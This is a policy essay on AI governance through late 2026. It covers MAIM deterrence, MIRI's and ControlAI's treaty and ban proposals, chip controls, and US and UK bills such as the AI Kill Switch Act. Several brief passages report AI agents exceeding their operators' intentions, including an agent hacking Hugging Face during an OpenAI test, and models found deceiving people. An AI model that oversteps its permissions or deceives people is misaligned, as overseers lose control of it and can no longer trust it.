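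These replies support a filter, but not one set at 10²⁶ FLOP, because the large model would pass through it unexamined. California may soon lower that threshold. In November the state published recommendations for mandatory standards, independent testing and a power to cap AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes two bills that followed on December 7. AB 1 would lower SB 53's threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP and place outside evaluators inside AI companies. SB 27 would limit the share of computing that companies spend on AI research and delay the use of new models for that research.

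AB 1 would cover the large model, which is at five times the new threshold. If training became six times more efficient each year, then after about eleven months a developer could build a model with the same abilities below that threshold.

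## Can deterrence between states replace a treaty?

State and national laws cannot stop a foreign rival from building a dangerous AI system. MIRI and ControlAI would deal with rivals through a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that countries restrain one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Governments could start making such threats without a treaty, but to make them reliable they would probably need agreed limits and inspections, which are most of what a treaty would contain.

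### Three parts of one strategy

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strategy combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence is meant for powerful states, which have a lot to lose. Terrorists and other rogue actors may not respond to threats, so under nonproliferation governments would keep them from getting AI chips and dangerous models. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares this nonproliferation effort to the programs that secured nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in former Soviet states. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces.

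The proposed form of deterrence is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI system before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They add that the saboteur could remain anonymous, because a state that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it doesn't know who would carry it out.

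### What has to be true

MAIM is both a prediction about what states will do and a recommendation to make the resulting standoff more stable. The argument has five steps:

| Step | What must be true |
| --- | --- |
| A bid for AI dominance threatens other states | The winner could overpower them or lose control of its system, and they realize this in time |
| Rivals detect the bid | A dangerous project looks different from ordinary AI work and takes long enough for them to respond |
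| Rivals can disable it | Sabotage does more than cause a short delay |
| Rivals are willing to disable it | They fear the project more than they fear retaliation |
| So no state makes the bid | The leading state believes the threat and would rather hold back than fight |

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, reduces these steps to three claims and estimates how likely each is, assuming the United States leads and China feels threatened. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is

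0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent.

By the same figures, the chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 17 percent.

These are one person's guesses, and a refusal to back down would not necessarily mean war. But if the guesses are roughly right, deterrence would lead to about two confrontations in which neither side backed down for every three times it worked.

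### Would a lead be decisive?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney questioned whether either country could gain a decisive advantage, since the two were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems take over AI research.

Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to dominance. Delaney points out that a country can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that even an exotic attack on its launchers might leave dozens of warheads usable. China might then feel safe enough to tolerate an American lead.

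This objection doesn't refute the first step, because a misaligned system could threaten China even if the US government had no hostile plans. If China's government expected the United States to lose control of its AI, it would have much the same reason to interfere as if it expected an American attack. But it would have to believe that superintelligence was coming, and Delaney wrote in late 2025 that influential people in China seemed more skeptical than their American counterparts that language models would lead to it.

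### Where is the red line?

Deterrence usually depends on a red line, an action that triggers the threatened response. Hendrycks's main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human involvement.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft treaty, tests this idea against seven conditions for successful deterrence. A state must be unable to commit the forbidden act without crossing the red line, its rivals must be able to see it cross, and everyone must know where the line is. The rivals must be able and willing to carry out their threat. The threatened harm must exceed what the state hopes to gain, and its leaders must actually compare the two.

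Abecassis thinks MAIM's biggest problem is its red line. AI systems take over research gradually, so a company could keep giving them more of the work without any single step seeming to justify an attack.

Progress is also hard to see from outside. A model trained to write better software will probably be better at AI research too, whether or not its developer wanted that. Even the developer can't reliably predict how good it will be, and better tools can improve it after training. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge all this from stolen documents and intercepted messages.

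Deterrence could also fail if automated research produced superintelligence within days or weeks, because rivals might not notice until too late. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the process at months to years. That would help, but governments would not have all of that time to respond. If the process took six months, and a government needed two months to notice and one to decide what to do, it would have three months left to try mild sabotage, wait for a reaction and perhaps try something stronger.

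Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems to want to test the limit. Courts likewise enforce laws that require "reasonable" behavior.

Vagueness works better in these cases than it would for AI research, because everyone, including the government responsible, knows that shutting down another country's electricity grid is extreme. A company that lets its AI systems run more experiments each month may not think it has crossed a line, and its rivals may not know that it has.

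*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with espionage and add inspections later. They think espionage is feasible because security at most AI companies is lax, so the early stage of MAIM would depend on security staying that way.

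### Can sabotage stop a project?

Abecassis expects sabotage to slow AI development more than stop it. Developers monitor training closely and save copies of the model during it, so after an attack they could return to the last good copy. The Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips would be harder to destroy with malware because they come from several makers and sit in many data centers, whose operators could cut the power once an attack began. In tabletop exercises, Abecassis has often seen the American and Chinese teams sabotage each other while both kept developing AI more slowly, though he notes that the sample is small.

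Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are more fragile. The largest data centers are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily, and powerful states could block supplies of the best hardware for months or years. Developers could protect themselves, but only by spending time and money they need for the race.

More violent methods would probably work. Delaney ranks possible attacks by severity, from cyberattacks and cable cutting, through assassinations and missile strikes, to nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which could disable electronics across a continent and set AI back by years. But governments would be most willing to carry out the attacks that are least likely to succeed.

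Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND raised a related problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its AI program loses the program, and so does a state whose program falls to sabotage. It might as well try. Let V be the value a state puts on winning, q the chance that sabotage stops it, and K whatever sabotage costs it beyond the lost program. If giving up is worth zero, the state gains by racing when

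(1 − q) × V > q × K.

If K is zero, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to work. If sabotage succeeds 90 percent of the time, K must be at least a ninth of V to deter the state. If it succeeds half the time, K must be at least as large as V. Unreliable sabotage therefore has to come with heavy punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis warns that MAIM would be pushed toward threatening such punishment, and that these threats are more likely to escalate than threats to block a project.

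The calculation also assumes that a state loses nothing by giving up. A state that expects its rival to continue would lose by stopping, so it would be even harder to deter. It would need some assurance that the rival was stopping too, which a threat alone does not provide.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. Threats tied to the most dangerous methods, such as fully automated research, could encourage that state to choose safer ones. If it spent heavily on protecting its data centers and refused to negotiate, other states would learn its intentions. This is a good case for making threats, but the race might continue even if they are right, and MIRI's treaty is supposed to prevent that.

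MAIM is also hard to reconcile with the strategy's goal of nonproliferation. According to Delaney, someone who wants MAIM to work should favor remote data centers, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should not want the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to monitor the work. But criminals and terrorists might exploit the same weaknesses to steal a model. Hendrycks and Khoja advise only against defenses that would look like a drastic escalation, which leaves room for protection against ordinary thieves, but companies would still have to stop skilled criminals while leaving foreign intelligence services able to get in.

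### Would the threats lead to war?

Rehman and colleagues also warned that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this could happen but blame the AI race. They argue that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' work, even if MAIM had never been proposed. They regard sabotage as a form of self-defense against the real aggression, a bid for total dominance.

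Their remedy is an escalation ladder. Governments would begin with mild, covert interference and become more forceful only if the rival continued. Meanwhile, the two sides would discuss what each considers unacceptable. An early cyberattack would serve partly as a warning. Critics say that attacks on another country's civilian companies are far outside normal behavior, but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

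An escalation ladder is probably safer than unplanned attacks, but each side has to read the other's signals correctly. A government might mistake a warning for the start of a larger attack, especially during a crisis over Taiwan. Hendrycks and Khoja also mainly compare MAIM with an uncontrolled race. Their case against a treaty is weaker, and they acknowledge that the more stable forms of MAIM would include verification and enforcement.

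### MIRI would also use force

MIRI does not object to threats as such. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Time in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Scher and colleagues describe deterrence, including the strikes their draft treaty allows, as "core to the effectiveness of the agreement".

But the treaty would draw the red line much earlier than MAIM, under which rivals wait for signs that a project is becoming dangerous. A country would violate the treaty just by keeping a large cluster of chips outside the monitored facilities or exceeding the limit on training. Abecassis recommends similarly early red lines, when advanced chips are made or collected in data centers, because rivals can observe both. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

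The treaty also avoids the circular demand for inspections, since members would admit inspectors when they joined, before anyone had accused them of anything.

This arrangement is least convincing when the suspect is one of the two leading powers. The Executive Council would review every strike and could act against a member that misused force, but the United States or China could veto any finding against itself. If one of them ran a secret project and refused inspection, the other would face the same choice as under MAIM, but with better information and a clearer idea of what counts as a violation.

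In *The Coalition*, Abecassis argues that deterrence would not be enough, because some governments and companies believe they would win the race and be safe. Countries would therefore have to make it impossible for such governments and companies to build superintelligence. He compares the treaty to wartime alliances between enemies, such as the one in which China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. He admits that the threat from AI is less clear than that of an invading army. The Chinese example is also less encouraging than it sounds, since the two sides resumed fighting each other after Japan's defeat.

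An alliance would need the United States and China, but not every country. MIRI argues elsewhere that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could detect and deter projects outside it. Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation" because they doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt without some way to detect and stop cheating. Both therefore agree that an effective halt needs inspections and force. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with threats and hope that they lead to inspections, whereas MIRI wants countries to agree on the limits before anyone has to carry out a threat.

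### ControlAI: nobody stops first

In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour propose another way to begin, with an agreement whose rules take effect only when enough countries have joined. No country would then have to stop first and hope that others follow. They call an American ban on new data centers "unilateral disarmament", because chips and existing AI systems also have military, scientific and economic uses, and China could carry on.

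They make an exception for superintelligence itself. They argue that a country should ban it even if others do not, because a system nobody can control threatens the country that builds it. The country therefore loses nothing by giving up superintelligence, though it would lose something by giving up the precursors.

ControlAI's British bill doesn't follow this distinction closely. It would ban automated AI research, a precursor, without waiting for other countries to act. Britain might accept the disadvantage because it has few leading AI developers to lose. The United States would have much more to lose, and by Leahy and Alfour's reasoning it should wait for an agreement before adopting the same rule.

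A conditional agreement, which takes effect only once the required countries have joined, protects countries from being bound alone, but it can be delayed for years. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, needs ratification by 44 named states and has still not come into force. The United States and China are among those that have not ratified it. An AI agreement that required fewer ratifications could start sooner, but it would reassure the United States or China only if both had to ratify it before it took effect.

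Once the rules took effect, Leahy and Alfour would have states enforce them through mutual verification, export controls, sanctions and, against a state that pursued superintelligence, the right of self-defense. So they too ultimately rely on force, although they give far less detail than MIRI about when a country could use it.

### Can a chip lead be traded for a halt?

The Action Fund wants the United States to stay ahead in chips, and a halt would need China's consent. These two aims may support each other, because a lead in chips gives Washington something to offer. For example, China could get access to better hardware by joining MIRI's treaty. That access would have some value to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between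 its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centers.

A lead also gives a country time to negotiate. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up within about six months of an American pause, which leaves little time for talks. With a two-year lead, the United States could pause first and still be ahead when the negotiations ended.

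The same controls could make China less willing to agree to a halt. Chinese leaders may see the controls as an attempt to keep their country weak, and a halt as a way to make that weakness permanent. MIRI's draft treaty gives them some reason to think so. Scher and colleagues say the United States would give up its technological lead in AI, but the draft also restricts research into better chips and better ways of making them. Chinese chipmakers would stay behind their foreign competitors for as long as the halt lasted, even if Chinese companies could buy foreign chips.

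Export controls can also make a halt harder to verify. They encourage smuggling, and inspectors would later have to find the smuggled chips. They also give China a reason to build its own factories, which reduces what the United States can offer. If a bid for dominance justifies sabotage, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, a growing American lead could eventually provoke the attacks that MAIM is meant to make unnecessary.

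A country can therefore seek both a lead and a halt only if it is willing to give up much of the lead in exchange for the halt. MIRI currently advises, among other things, keeping the advanced chip industry in a small group of countries and setting up hotlines with China, but it wants that control so that a coalition can later enforce limits on everyone. The Action Fund wants stricter controls to maintain American leadership, which would be a reason to keep them even if China accepted inspections. If Washington intends to keep its lead permanently, it has little to offer in exchange for a halt.

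### The talks of autumn 2026

The United States and China can compete over chips and still talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no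 written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

Scher and colleagues describe a gradual path to a treaty, and these steps resemble its beginning. The military commitment would extend a 2024 agreement between the two countries on keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons. An incident channel could also help under MAIM, because a government could use it to ask about a suspicious project before attacking. None of these commitments limits how large a model either country may train or lets inspectors into a data center.

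Meanwhile, chip controls became stricter on November 19, when a US rule began requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule covers rented chips, which the Chip Security Act's location checks would miss.

The sequence fits both views of the chip lead. China kept talking while the controls tightened, so the controls did not destroy all trust and may even have encouraged China to talk. But China has not publicly accepted any limit on AI development in return. The United States could test the two views more clearly by offering to relax the rule on rented chips for any data center that let both countries inspect what its customers were training.

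## Do modest laws help or hinder a ban?

Neither Congress nor the British Parliament had banned superintelligence by early December 2026, and most of the AI bills that legislators considered that year would let companies keep building more capable models, subject to tests, reports or emergency orders. The year's record suggests that people who want a ban should usually support such modest laws, because legislators copied earlier laws and then proposed stricter ones, and because a ban would need many of the same inspectors and records. The clearest exception is a weak national law that stops states from passing stronger ones.

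### What modest laws can build

Bullock thinks the United States may need serious AI regulation within ten years, and possibly within two. He argues that only the federal government has the expertise and money to carry it out, and that it cannot acquire the necessary skills in a few months, so he wants Congress to start building an agency now.

An episode in June 2026 supports him. The Trump administration was worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models, so it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using one of them, Fable 5. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock doesn't say whether this was wise, but he objects that the government seemed surprised and had to improvise with powers Congress granted for other purposes.

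A halt would require much more preparation. MIRI's draft treaty would give officials 120 days to register large chip clusters, and would also require them to approve training runs and monitor research. A government with an experienced AI agency could at least start with that agency's staff. The Great American AI Act, a draft that two members of Congress released in June, would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) $100 million a year and the power to license private auditors.

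Modest laws also give legislators something to copy. According to Bullock, some of the draft's transparency rules came almost word for word from California's SB 53, and New York and Illinois have nearly the same rules.

An agency can still do its job badly. Bullock concedes that the Commerce Secretary, whose department would help write the rules, has been skeptical of AI safety concerns. He thinks the law might be worth having anyway, because the powers would already exist if officials became more willing to use them.

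### What modest laws can cost

Once an official has approved a model, its developer can cite the approval against calls for a ban. This would be a serious problem for MIRI, which doubts that any test can reveal what a superintelligence would do.

A weak law can also give false assurance. Bullock reports that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a safety plan that describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms. Illinois will require audits, but AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, who may compete for their business by being lenient. A legislator who doesn't look closely could conclude that these states have dealt with the problem. But gaps in a law can attract attention. After SB 53's reporting rule failed to cover OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, California legislators responded with stricter bills.

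Legislatures also have limited time. How much a distraction costs depends on how likely a ban was in the first place. Suppose a modest law would prevent 5 percent of catastrophes and a ban would prevent all of them. Let p be the chance of a ban without the modest law, and q the chance with it. The modest law reduces the overall risk if

0.95 × (1 − q) < 1 − p.

If p is 5 percent, the modest law is worth passing as long as it leaves any chance of a ban. If p is 20 percent, it is worth passing only if q stays above about 16 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why optimists about a ban should worry more than pessimists about distractions.

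### Where the four groups stand

ControlAI is the most critical of partial measures. Leahy and Alfour write that policies that do not directly target superintelligence "will predictably fail at addressing these risks". MIRI is more accommodating and regards the laws Congress could easily pass as mostly stepping stones. Dan Hendrycks of CAIS called for a pause in November, which suggests that he has moved toward ControlAI's view. Palisade plans to help officials prepare proposals for when events create demand for them.

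ControlAI does not apply its principle strictly. It supports the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, according to Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). The article names only some of the bill's supporters, so the absence of MIRI, CAIS and Palisade from the article doesn't show that they opposed the bill.

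### Would the Kill Switch Act stop a superintelligence?

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the act would require companies to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful AI systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. They could be liable for up to $2 million a day for violations, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

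The act covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and the company offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Earnings of $500 million a year are about $1.4 million a day, so even the smaller fine could exceed a company's income from the system. But a newly released model would have no earnings from the previous year, so it might not be covered at first unless regulators treated it as part of an older product. The act also would not cover a company that built a superintelligence for its own use.

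The bill Lieu and Moran introduced might not have covered the Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier. The agent was using an unreleased model in an internal test, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing.

ControlAI's support makes sense if it thinks a ban would also need the power to shut down an AI system. But the act has large gaps as a way to prevent superintelligence. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January, when unfinished bills expire.

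### A modest law that blocks stronger ones

For three years, the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Some commentators thought this would affect only the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Bullock would have considered losing those laws a fair exchange for similar federal rules, but he expected courts to interpret the phrase more broadly.

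Three years is a long time in AI. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of

6³ = 216.

A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP when the law takes effect would need about 5 × 10²³ FLOP by the end. States would have to leave the response to Congress, even if Congress did nothing more.

The draft became the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan announced a revision that would override weaker state laws but keep those that offer more protection.

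If Congress had passed the June draft, it would probably have prevented California from adopting AB 1, the December bill that would put outside evaluators inside AI companies. This is the strongest case against supporting every modest law. The CAIS Action Fund does not appear to have taken a position on pre-emption of state laws.

### From reporting rules to limits on research

By December 4, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026): Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

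The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve, restrict the resources used to develop them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. ControlAI's British bill would make such research a crime, while the SAFE AI Act would leave the decision to regulators.

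The SAFE AI Act would not ban superintelligence, but it would give the Commerce Secretary a power that many ban advocates want, which is to issue emergency orders halting dangerous work. The Secretary could do this almost immediately, while most of the bill's rules would take 18 months to come into force. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, training would become about fifteen times more efficient in that time.

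The bill also takes up an idea from the July letter by AI company employees, who asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter resembles the position of Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, though it isn't evidence of what the four groups think.

IFP proposes a form of pacing much milder than a halt. Officials would identify the riskiest kinds of automated research and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing toward safety research or new uses of existing AI. IFP acknowledges that AI might still improve much faster than it does today. A ban advocate could reasonably fear that politicians would adopt this version and consider the matter settled.

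These bills weaken the claim that modest laws use up political attention. In June, the leading bipartisan proposal was to replace state laws with federal transparency and audit requirements. Six months later, a bipartisan draft proposed letting regulators limit AI research. The summer's incidents probably explain much of this change, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier proposals helped, but they did not prevent it.

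### A ban that could cover today's AI

The October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that people can do so safely. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, critics including the policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the statement did not explain how a ban would work. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details.

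Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar supplied many of those details in September 2026. Their bill summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules.

They define superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". MIRI's definition is much stricter, requiring AI to surpass people in all capacities. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would ban systems with certain precursor traits, including the ability to deceive humans.

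Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. This is a fair objection. IFP cites research in which current models significantly outperformed human virologists on questions about laboratory work, and in one experiment Anthropic's models did better than two human researchers on an open AI safety problem. Other tests have found models deceiving people. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and the new department would supervise the removal of some dangerous abilities. But if the definition covers models that millions of people already use, officials will have to either ban those models or ignore the wording.

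The bill is also closer to licensing than its name suggests. After the pause, companies could develop permitted systems if they submitted plans in advance and got final approval before public release. Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* presents this approach as holding companies to promises they already made. Anthropic, for example, said in 2023 that it would pause if its models outpaced its safeguards.

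The response to Sanders and Casar's bill suggests that groups that support a modest law may not support a ban. The Alliance for Secure AI and ControlAI both backed the Kill Switch Act. The Alliance's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised Sanders and Casar for confronting the problem but wanted "a more measured approach".

ControlAI's reasoning supports only part of Sanders and Casar's bill. Leahy and Alfour would accept a national ban on superintelligence itself, but the bill's pause would also restrict precursors to superintelligence without waiting for China.

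### Why does ControlAI reject a data center ban?

Leahy and Alfour make this argument most fully about proposals to ban new data centers in the United States. They think AI companies could easily get around such a ban, even though it sounds drastic. Companies already have many data centers and could spend more of their money on better algorithms. As evidence, they cite AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's estimates that the early language model GPT-2 may have cost $43,000 to train, while an equivalent model now costs about $73. Companies could also build data centers in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, and foreign developers would be free to continue.

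They also object that an American ban would take a "leap of faith" that rivals would follow, which is why they prefer a conditional agreement.

There is a good case that a data center ban would not be enough, but a weaker one that it would achieve nothing. The GPT-2 figures show how cheaply developers can now reproduce an old model, but a new frontier model may still need far more computing power than its predecessor. The US government could also use export controls to make it harder to move chips abroad. A ban would probably slow American companies somewhat, so whether to adopt one depends on how valuable that delay is if China keeps building.

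Data center bans would slow AI research, but IFP opposes them because they would also prevent people from using the new computing power to solve other problems. It fears that politicians might rush to adopt such bans if AI causes serious disruption and the government has nothing better prepared. On this view, modest laws help because they make a badly designed ban less likely. ControlAI would agree with IFP about data centers, but would want governments to go beyond modest laws.

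### What happened in Britain

Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI drafted, was unlikely to pass from the start. Out-Law notes that members of Parliament outside the government rarely get enough parliamentary time to pass a law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of the two houses asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for November 13.

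Sobel had also worked with ControlAI on a narrower measure, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to ControlAI, it would let a minister order British data centers to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency. The government rejected the idea of a kill switch too. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

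This is true of a model running in Texas, but the amendment could still stop one running in a British data center. The government's objection also applies at least as strongly to Sobel's ban, so ControlAI gained little by asking for less, at least at first.

In October the government proposed its own clause for the same cybersecurity bill. The clause would give officials broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). ControlAI's campaign may have contributed, but the summer's incidents are at least as likely an explanation. In September the AI minister, Narayan, had told Parliament that agents had gone beyond their operators' intentions at OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). Later that month Narayan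 (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

Pressure for further regulation grew in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including no power to stop dangerous AI and no controls on AI that companies use internally. The next day the House of Commons was due to hold its first main-chamber debate on regulating advanced AI (Davies, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, 2026). On November 30 Burnham said countries must unite behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

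A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that no one country could pass an AI law, and warned that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Foreign companies might withdraw their models over a strict testing law as well as a ban, so a modest law would not necessarily avoid this problem.

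| Measure | Main effect | Latest reported status, by December 7, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Lets officials order a shutdown | In a House committee |
| Great American AI Act (US) | Federal rules and three years of pre-emption | Became the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan is revising |
| MONITOR Act (US) | Requires approval before release | New Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Government testing and possible limits on research | Discussion draft |
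| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Bans superintelligence and pauses advanced AI | Unveiled on September 23 |
| Sobel's bill (UK) | Bans superintelligence and restricts its precursors | Introduced on September 8 without government support |
| Kill-switch amendment (UK) | Lets a minister shut down data centers | Government rejected the idea in September |
| Inspection clause (UK) | Lets officials inspect and test AI companies | Government proposed it in October |

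### Which demands fit together?

A country could adopt many of the groups' demands at once. It could introduce the chip registry and location checks that the CAIS Action Fund wants, Palisade's interviews with AI company employees, and a power to order shutdowns, and still ban superintelligence or join MIRI's treaty. These measures would make the treaty easier to enforce, because inspectors would already know where many of the chips were and who was doing the research. ControlAI's national ban also fits the treaty, which leaves each member to set its own penalties.

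Other demands are legally compatible but compete for politicians' attention. The Kill Switch Act, the three frontier AI bills and Sanders and Casar's ban all need time in Congress and support from many of the same politicians. In Britain, a minister who had won the power to inspect AI companies could claim that Sobel's bill was no longer needed. Sanders and Casar avoid some of this competition by putting a ban and a licensing system in one bill, but a politician who wants only the licenses may reject the whole bill.

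Some demands contradict each other. Federal pre-emption could prevent California from passing another bill like SB 1047. ControlAI's earlier licensing plan would have allowed some training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, which MIRI's treaty would forbid. A permanent American lead in AI chips is hard to combine with a halt that needs China's consent. An American pause that began before China agreed to pause would satisfy Sanders and Casar, but Leahy and Alfour would consider it unilateral disarmament.
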